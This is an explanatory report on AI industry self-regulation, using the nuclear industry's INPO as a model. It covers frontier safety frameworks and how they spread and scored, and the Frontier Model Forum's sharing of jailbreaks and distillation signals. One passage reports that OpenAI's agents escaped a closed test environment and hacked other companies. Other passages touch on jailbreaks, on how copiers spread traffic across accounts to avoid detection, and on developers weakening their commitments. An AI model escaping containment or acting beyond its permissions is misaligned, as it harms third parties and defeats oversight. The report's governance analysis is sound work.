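Members must also report their incidents. They submit more than 2,000 reports a year, usually within 50 days of the event, and INPO removes the plant's name from any lesson it circulates. After one station found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which could have disabled the generator, other stations inspected theirs before anything failed. For the most serious events, INPO issues recommendations that every member must act on, and its inspectors check compliance.

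Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges sites with better INPO grades less. It is a mutual insurer, so its customers own it and bear one another's losses. Its staff may read the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and the oil-spill commission thought it would probably lose its coverage, though none had tried. INPO can suspend a member, but in 2007 it said it had never needed to.

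### Peach Bottom

Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, including employees sleeping on the job. The company failed to fix the problems, and in March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's board to replace its management, and in 1988 the top executives lost their jobs. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO brought this about by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

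The oil-spill commission considered the episode formative for INPO's authority. The episode also clearly shows a closed forum changing a decision, since INPO helped remove people whom the board had kept until then. But private criticism had failed for more than two years. It worked only after the NRC had closed the plant, at a daily cost to the company, and INPO had broken its own confidentiality.

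World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, also persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems. In 2006 the accrediting board that INPO supports put 12 training programs at two stations on probation, and both stations had to upgrade their programs to keep their accreditation.

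### Did the plants become safer?

In the early 1980s, according to INPO, a typical American plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

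INPO was one of several possible causes. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits regulation, enforcement and the protest movements that learned to find each plant's faults. Operators gained decades of experience and replaced worn-out equipment. From the late 1990s, some states opened electricity generation to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. INPO's own head of industry strategy, Jeff Place, gives the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

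Researchers can't separate these causes the way they did in the chemical industry, because every American operator belongs to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 MIT study modeled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Competition had barely begun by then, so it can't account for that result. But an unplanned shutdown costs about $10 million even in a simple case, so plants had a financial reason to improve on these measures, just as chemical companies had one to prevent accidents.

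The lack of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. About 100 reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 2,000 chance of melting down in a year, one would expect 2.25 meltdowns, but there would still be an 11 percent chance of none. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of none would be 64 percent. The record favors the lower risk but doesn't rule out one five times as high, so near misses are important evidence.

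### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

The worst near miss came to light in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Boric acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressurized water. The corrosion had gone on for years, so INPO's teams, which came about every two years, would have visited while it was under way. The NRC had missed it too, and had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

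INPO called the event a defining moment and blamed it partly on a weak safety culture at the plant. It told every station to study the case and investigate any unexplained abnormal condition, and later reported that all of them had followed its recommendations. In 2003 it began special inspections for this kind of corrosion. Peer review had not found the hole, but the system for spreading lessons worked well once someone had.

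INPO doesn't publish its grades, so outsiders have no regular way to check how it rated Davis-Besse beforehand. Members agree to keep its reports confidential and avoid using them in lawsuits. A good argument for confidentiality is that a manager will admit more to a visiting engineer than to a regulator or an opposing lawyer. INPO does notify the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, and it encourages plants to let NRC staff read its reports on site.

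The public can't see INPO's ratings. According to the oil-spill commission, seven to ten sites had a grade of 3 or 4 at any given time, and people living nearby couldn't find out whether theirs was one of them. They could read the NRC's findings, but the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." Neighbors have to trust that INPO is strict, because they could hardly tell if it were lenient.

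### Could AI developers build an equivalent?

Five conditions helped make INPO effective. It has few members, so a chief executive who gets a bad grade has to face all the others. An accident at one member's plant would hurt them all. A strong regulator can close a plant that ignores its peers. The plants are similar enough to grade on one scale and to learn from one another's breakdowns. Finally, a bad grade costs money. INPO also does not lobby for nuclear power. The oil-spill commission thought this was important because the American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards, and industry officials said those standards had fallen to a level that almost every operator could already meet.

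Several writers have proposed something similar for AI. Trout thinks developers need to police one another as the utilities did, and that their existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is still far from resembling INPO. Trout proposes that governments require insurance against AI catastrophes in a way that encourages developers to form a mutual insurer. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that such an insurer enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund Trout's 2025 paper. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI industry bodies from nuclear power and aviation, and *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, 2026)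 calls AI companies hostages of one another. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are planning a standards body modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, rather than INPO.

Only a handful of companies build the strongest AI models, and all the major ones except xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, according to the legal publication Lawfare. But every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, and a single reckless AI developer could do the damage that the others fear. Meta's chief executive reportedly advised President Trump against a joint standards body (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). No American forum could compel foreign developers to join.

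INPO now has a similar problem with newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government program for new reactors was in INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. A former NRC official told Camacho that startups haven't seen INPO's benefits and tend to regard it as red tape.

The condition of shared fate holds only partly for AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and stall the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did to nuclear power. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies. OpenAI paused its own training, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how hard it is for any one lab to slow down when its rivals may carry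 on. Most utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own territory, so they lost no customers by closing a plant or helping another utility. AI developers sell to the same customers, so one company's scandal may bring business to its rivals.

The United States has no AI agency with powers like the NRC's to license nuclear plants and shut them down. Trump opposes creating one, and Gadinis (2026) agrees in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferring independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House would control. Peach Bottom is evidence against relying on audits alone, since INPO's inspectors had found the problems there years before anyone acted on them. The nuclear industry may soon provide another test, because Nieh plans to cut NRC inspections on the grounds that the industry's safety culture is strong. That culture, however, developed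 under a regulator that inspected closely.

American reactors are mostly of two types and run for decades, so a fault in one generator is a useful warning to the owners of similar ones. AI developers replace their models within months, so a grade from an inspection every two years would usually describe a system the company no longer sold. Inspectors on loan from other AI companies would also see trade secrets. Developers could still compare some things, such as how they protect their models from theft or how an agent escaped a test, so INPO's incident reports might be easier to copy than its grades.

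AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' mutual insurer, which charges operators more when their safety is poor. Trout reported in January 2026 that some insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their policies (*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*), and Allen described a wider retreat that September (*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). An insurer that won't cover AI can't reward careful developers with lower premiums. Friedman proposes instead that AI companies be collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would give each a financial reason to watch the others (*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, 2025).

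Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Trout notes that federal law has required all reactor operators to share the largest losses from an accident at any one plant since 1975. But the operators founded INPO only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

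## How frontier safety frameworks passed from one AI developer to the next

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first safety framework for frontier AI (the most capable models) in September 2023, and at least eleven other companies have since published their own. These frameworks are public, unlike INPO's grades, so anyone can compare their wording and look for what one company took from another.

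### METR's design and Anthropic's first policy

The design came mainly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and then went by the name ARC Evals. It was already advising several organizations on what it called responsible scaling policies when Anthropic published one on September 19, 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what a good policy should cover:

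- which test results would mean that a model is too dangerous for the developer's current protections
- what those protections are
- how the developer will test for early signs of danger
- what it will do if its protections aren't ready, including whether it will pause
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word

If a model could help would-be terrorists make a bioweapon, its developer has to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The developer shouldn't deploy the model, even internally, if it can't stop users from getting that help. If it can't protect the weights, it should stop developing models with such capabilities until its security improves.

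METR thought this conditional form would appeal both to people who feared a catastrophe and to people who thought those fears overblown, because a developer would promise to stop if tests found warning signs and to continue if they found nothing. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a policy within months, that outsiders would compare and criticize the policies, and that governments would later draw on the experience and hire the people who had it. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and after readers complained, it clarified that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

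In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration." It loosely modeled its AI safety levels on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to have stronger security before training such a model, and to have experts try to get dangerous help out of it before deployment. It also promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

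Anthropic set the tests to trigger early and repeated them often, so that they would give a warning before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer and tested after every fourfold increase. If danger began at 60 units, for example, the tests would trigger from 10 units on. A model that triggered nothing at 9.9 units would be tested again by 39.6, well short of 60. Anthropic also tested every three months, because a finished model can become more capable when people find better ways to use it.

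Most of the evidence on this first step suggests that the practice spread through professional advice. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that ARC Evals' framework "inspired our approach." Governments were also interested in such policies. Anthropic cited policy proposals from Britain, the European Union and the United States, and many of its level 2 measures repeated promises it had made to the White House that July. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, welcomed Britain's support for such policies and said the company would like every frontier developer to adopt one.

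### From three companies to twelve

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were next. Anthropic (2026) says that both adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, and it counts this as a success for its plan to start a "race to the top," in which rivals compete to have better safeguards. The timing is consistent with imitation, but METR had been advising several organizations, and shared advice can make frameworks similar even if companies never study one another's. In a later document, OpenAI says its approach draws on the proposal "first introduced by METR," among other sources. Williams and Freund, however, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Both METR and Anthropic may have shaped these frameworks, and the published record isn't enough to separate their influence.

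Governments had more influence on the next group. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026.

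The other eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework for severe risks. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six, including the French developer Mistral, had published nothing. The government request persuaded some companies to write a framework, but it carried no penalty, so others could ignore their promise.

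Companies that did write a frontier safety framework could get help. METR's *Published company policies* offers developers draft frameworks and support, and the Frontier Model Forum has published a list of framework components. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates frameworks, helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its own. After governments asked for these frameworks, advisers and earlier adopters supplied much of their form.

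### What the companies copied, changed and left out

All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. But METR found capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment in only nine each, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven companies committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. This matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look harmless until someone finds a way around the refusal. As in the newsrooms' AI rules, agreement was greatest on general principles and weaker on commitments that might burden the organizations making them.

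The quotations METR collected make it possible to compare clauses. These are from the versions in force in late 2025:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons | The model gives novices meaningful help with known threats, beyond the tools available in 2021 | The model would "uniquely enable" a listed attack scenario |
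| When to test | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | Before deploying any frontier model | On an early version, with more tests if it performs well enough |
| When to stop development | When security isn't ready for a model that capable | At the "critical" level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards | At the "critical" level, if the company can't reduce the risk |

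Anthropic and OpenAI have almost the same threshold for weapons, based on what a person with basic training could do with the model's help. OpenAI added a fixed baseline so that its standard doesn't loosen as other AI tools improve. Microsoft's framework refers to a "medium-skilled actor" with a science or engineering education, and G42's refers to someone with introductory biology experience.

Meta's promise to stop applies only to a model that would "uniquely" enable an attack. A model does not meet that condition if a competitor's model already enables the same attack, so the promise becomes weaker as other companies release more dangerous models.

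The South Korean company Naver plans to test its models every three months, or sooner if a model's performance has increased sixfold. Anthropic's first policy had both numbers, but the sixfold figure was for its safety buffer, not its testing interval. Naver gives no source, and the match could be a coincidence. If Naver did take the figure from Anthropic, it dropped the buffer that the testing schedule relied on. Anthropic gave up three-month testing in October 2024 because it left teams too little time for thorough tests, but Naver still had the three-month interval in late 2025.

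Some companies changed what the framework covered. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and it excludes the risk of AI systems that copy themselves because it considers the research immature. xAI, the maker of Grok, set numerical conditions for deployment. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An auditor could easily check the MASK condition, but it still allows a model to be dishonest in nearly half of the test.

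### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed evaluation, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

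Scores range from 0 percent, for a subject the company doesn't mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. A framework that partly addresses a criterion gets 25 percent, and one that addresses it moderately well gets 50. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may." Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

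| Company | Framework before the Seoul summit | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | No | 24% |
| Meta | No | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | No | 18% |
| Amazon | No | 18% |
| xAI | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | 16% |
| Magic | No | 11% |
| Naver | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | 8% |

Low scores were to be expected, since the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach, so comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. In governance, it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent.

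The companies copied the outline of one another's frameworks but not the best provisions. Only G42 described a management committee for AI risk in any detail. Only Anthropic promised not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's board could reverse management's decisions, while most of the other frameworks gave the board little or no role. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and none had a real process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance.

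Later adopters had weaker frameworks by this measure. The three companies with frameworks before the summit average 29 percent, and the nine others average 16 percent. If the scores were unrelated to timing, three companies picked at random would rank this high in only 4 of 220 possible draws. But Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the difference, and Google DeepMind scored below two later adopters. The early companies had also revised their frameworks by 2025, so the scores don't compare first versions.

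Selection may explain the rest, because companies that worried more about catastrophic risk, or expected to build dangerous models sooner, had reason to write a framework early and put more into it. Magic, a small developer of coding models, postponed its full set of tests until its models passed a certain score on a coding benchmark. That is reasonable for a company behind the frontier, but it gives evaluators little to credit.

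The rankings also depend on who is scoring. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, assessed a wider range of safety practices and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI had scored the two companies almost equally.

### Did companies do what they wrote?

The scores assess only the written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with strong internal practices but little detail in its document would score too low, while one that broke its promises would score too high. xAI had committed to share its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking ability. xAI removed those thresholds from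 the final version, released in August.

The best evidence that a framework changed a company's decision comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 it activated its level 3 safeguards, although it could not establish that its models had crossed the threshold. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block content related to weapons. Anthropic says that the policy led it to build these, and that some other companies have since added similar classifiers. If so, a working safeguard spread between companies as well as written policies. However, Anthropic has an interest in the claim, and it might have built the classifiers anyway to meet demand for such protection.

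Anthropic also changed the standard in the month it first had to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a May 14, 2025 revision that removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a foreign state, from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand. The company argued that an attacker was more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but a company that writes its own standard, decides when it applies and revises it just before having to comply has less credibility than one that meets a standard somebody else controls.

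### Revisions and the behavior of rivals

Earlier revisions were similar. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced several exact requirements with general ones. It dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that nobody yet knew how large a buffer should be. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some of the original numbers were probably guesses. Still, outsiders can check "every three months" more easily than a requirement to use good judgment. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders need a log of changes and reasons to tell whether a revision fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment.

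Other revisions concerned what a company may do if its competitors are less careful. METR had recommended some flexibility from the beginning. It thought a developer that had tried every alternative, including lobbying hard for regulation, might in some scenarios continue despite the danger, but would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy allowed a substantial loosening of its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify making dangerous models of its own. According to Williams and Freund, the second version was more permissive and allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without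 equivalent protections.

In April 2025 OpenAI added its own clause, under which it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, security can count as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. No public evidence shows that one company copied the idea from another. All three faced the same competition, and METR had suggested this kind of flexibility in 2023.

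Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism. The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some risks. If one company already offers an unguarded model that can help make a bioweapon, terrorists can use that one, and a second adds little danger. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate danger, regardless of what other companies have released. If five such models each independently have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is nearly 5 percent, yet each company could truthfully call its own contribution small. Stelling and colleagues warn that when every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards together.

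### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and made the dependence on rivals explicit. It no longer promises to pause whenever it can't keep risk at an acceptable level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include security strong enough to resist theft by most governments, which Anthropic hasn't committed to providing on its own.

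Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. A laboratory trial could provide better evidence, but stronger models were available before it ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the security that the old policy implied was impossible for one company to achieve alone.

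Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards. They thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But breaking that promise by releasing a model without adequate protection would have damaged Anthropic's reputation more than releasing it with a report that admits the high risk and justifies the release. They also faulted Anthropic for doing too little to advocate the regulation that, by its own argument, was needed.

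Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards that the company could relax if other developers were careless, while the new one starts with looser ones and tightens them if others are careful. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk. It also promises "a significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost. The policy therefore commits Anthropic in writing to imitating good practice, though the company says it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

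In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising a fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 employees.

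Williams and Freund hoped that other developers would copy the risk reports, but feared that these companies would use Anthropic's example to justify dropping their own promises to pause without adding anything in return.

### From voluntary policy to legal requirement

California has made these voluntary frameworks mandatory for large frontier developers. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires them to write, publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds, safeguards and security. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also calls for large developers to publish and implement a framework.

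The European route to safety frameworks is less direct. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a code of practice from July 2025, which calls for a safety framework, or by other means. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists the code's four main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

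The law added to the risks that at least one company's documents cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. When OpenAI published it, Fortune reported criticism that testing for political disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI has since written a second document for California and the EU, which it says covers cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks in the European code. The evidence that legal pressure caused this change is stronger than the evidence for imitation at any earlier step.

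Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too, and says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the risks it considers most important. Separating the two may keep lawyers from removing ambitious promises that could otherwise lead to a fine. But it may also mean that no regulator enforces the stronger promises. Unless regulators also judge what frameworks contain, California's penalty could likewise reward vague ones, because a company that promises little has little to violate.

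Supporters of the frameworks can answer that a shared format is useful even when the first versions are weak. Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve companies clause by clause because all twelve had published documents on the same subject. Once one developer commits to annual outside audits, as G42 did, others find it harder to claim that such audits are impractical. The frameworks also gave legislators something to build on, which METR, Anthropic, and Williams and Freund all regard as a major purpose or achievement. Without them, lawmakers would have had to invent requirements for a technology that few people outside the companies had tested.

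The law could also adopt the companies' omissions. Edelman found this effect, known as legal endogeneity, in American employment law, where employers helped decide what counted as compliance. METR compared the frameworks' promises to halt deployment with the corresponding parts of the California law and the European code. The closest provision in the California law requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The European code is stricter, because developers who sign it agree to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. They must also define measurable levels of risk, which most of the companies' own frameworks lacked. But each company drafts its own levels, so the code's effect depends heavily on how closely the EU's AI Office examines them.

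### The Chinese developers

Some Chinese companies have adopted parts of the practice without publishing a framework. 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's index from late 2025 lists all three among the companies that had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments or published a framework.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed domestic safety commitments organized by a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterward. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields," and five more companies signed. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have also required public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues,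 these rules mainly concern content and ordinary security, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values," and do less about catastrophic risk.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the Western frameworks came from outside the big companies. In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that call for stronger protection and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. Its recommended tests for biological risks include LAB-Bench, a benchmark Anthropic has also used. The same combination of thresholds, tests and safeguards reached China through a research laboratory and an adviser, much as it had reached Anthropic through METR.

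Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory. They argue that the frameworks fit prevention and early warning, the first two stages of the emergency system China already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. A legal requirement would give Chinese developers a reason to publish what some of them may already do. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication, but it has not released the results.

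## The Frontier Model Forum and what its members share

AI developers publish their safety frameworks, but some of what they learn about dangerous capabilities and broken safeguards would help attackers if published. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 partly to share such information privately. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the forum still had six members in the summer of 2026.

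The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit with the US tax status of a business association. Its member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. At its launch, the founders also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. Such a board could offer an outside view, but the companies control the budget and the operating board.

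To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it reviews the safety of its models and that a review could delay or suspend a launch. It must also support outside research and commit to funding the forum's work for at least three years. The rule about delays is unusual for a membership condition because it concerns real decisions, but a company can meet it without ever having delayed a launch.

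The forum has three mandates: sharing information, developing good practice and advancing the science of AI safety. It has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations under the third, according to Meserole's written testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). The forum has a policy against lobbying, as INPO does, but it has announced no program like INPO's for inspecting or grading its members.

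### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the categories it covers:

| Category | What members may share |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways to defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) or corrupted training data |
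| Threats | Signs that someone is trying to break into or manipulate a model, including who they may be and how they work |
| Capabilities of concern | Evidence that models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, or could act dangerously on their own |

Suppose a researcher at one company finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. She sends it to her counterparts at the other five, who try it on their own models. If the prompt works, they can retrain their models or block it before an attacker discovers it. The forum tried something similar before the agreement, alerting researchers at other members to jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on misuse.

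Members may use the information they receive only for certain purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and detecting attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes, all limited to safety and security. The limits protect trade secrets and help members comply with competition law. They are easier to apply to information about a jailbreak than to information about a capability, because a company that learns what a rival's model can do can't forget it when planning its own products. The forum's public descriptions don't specify who would detect misuse or what the penalty would be.

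The forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government authority after specified events, usually because the law requires it. Sharing is voluntary and continuous, and it can include near misses too minor to report. The forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report, so it wants governments to keep the two separate. INPO relies on the same argument for candor, but it also requires its members to report incidents and notifies the NRC of serious problems. The forum's members choose what to share, and its public documents mention no duty to pass any of it to a regulator.

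### What members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year in its *Progress Update*. It said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity.

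The update does not include a count of exchanges, an example of a safeguard that a member changed, or any outside check. In May the Frontier Model Forum went further, claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms," but again gave no example. The claim is plausible, since a company that receives a working jailbreak has good reason to block it, but the only evidence for it comes from the Forum, which the member companies fund and oversee.

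The forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May, and its *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July 2026, lists no announcement that a trial had begun. Just Security's August article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the forum's members include no startups and that SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, is not a member either. A jailbreak that the members have blocked might therefore still work on Grok.

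### Copying models through their outputs

More is known about how members have handled distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it without permission by sending a model huge numbers of prompts and collecting the replies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that the copy may gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) cites public reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of replies from American models.

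Developers could detect more of this copying by working together. Suppose a copier opens 300 accounts at each of three companies and keeps each account's traffic low enough to look like an ordinary customer's, so no single company notices anything odd. If the three compared their records, they might find the same prompts coming from the same network. They could check for matching prompts without revealing customers' messages by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Identical prompts have identical hashes, but changing one word changes the hash. A careful copier could therefore avoid a match, so the companies would also need to compare patterns of behavior.

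On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the forum to detect and publicly report Chinese copying, according to the FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. Two months later, Meserole told a House subcommittee that antitrust law had made the forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that members had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

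Meserole's testimony leaves open whether the three companies had started comparing signs of copying, but it shows that the forum had done less than April's announcement might suggest. His testimony is more credible than the progress update because it makes the forum look less effective. Still, he had a reason to emphasize the obstacle because he was asking the government for clearer antitrust guidance.

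### How members' habits become good practice

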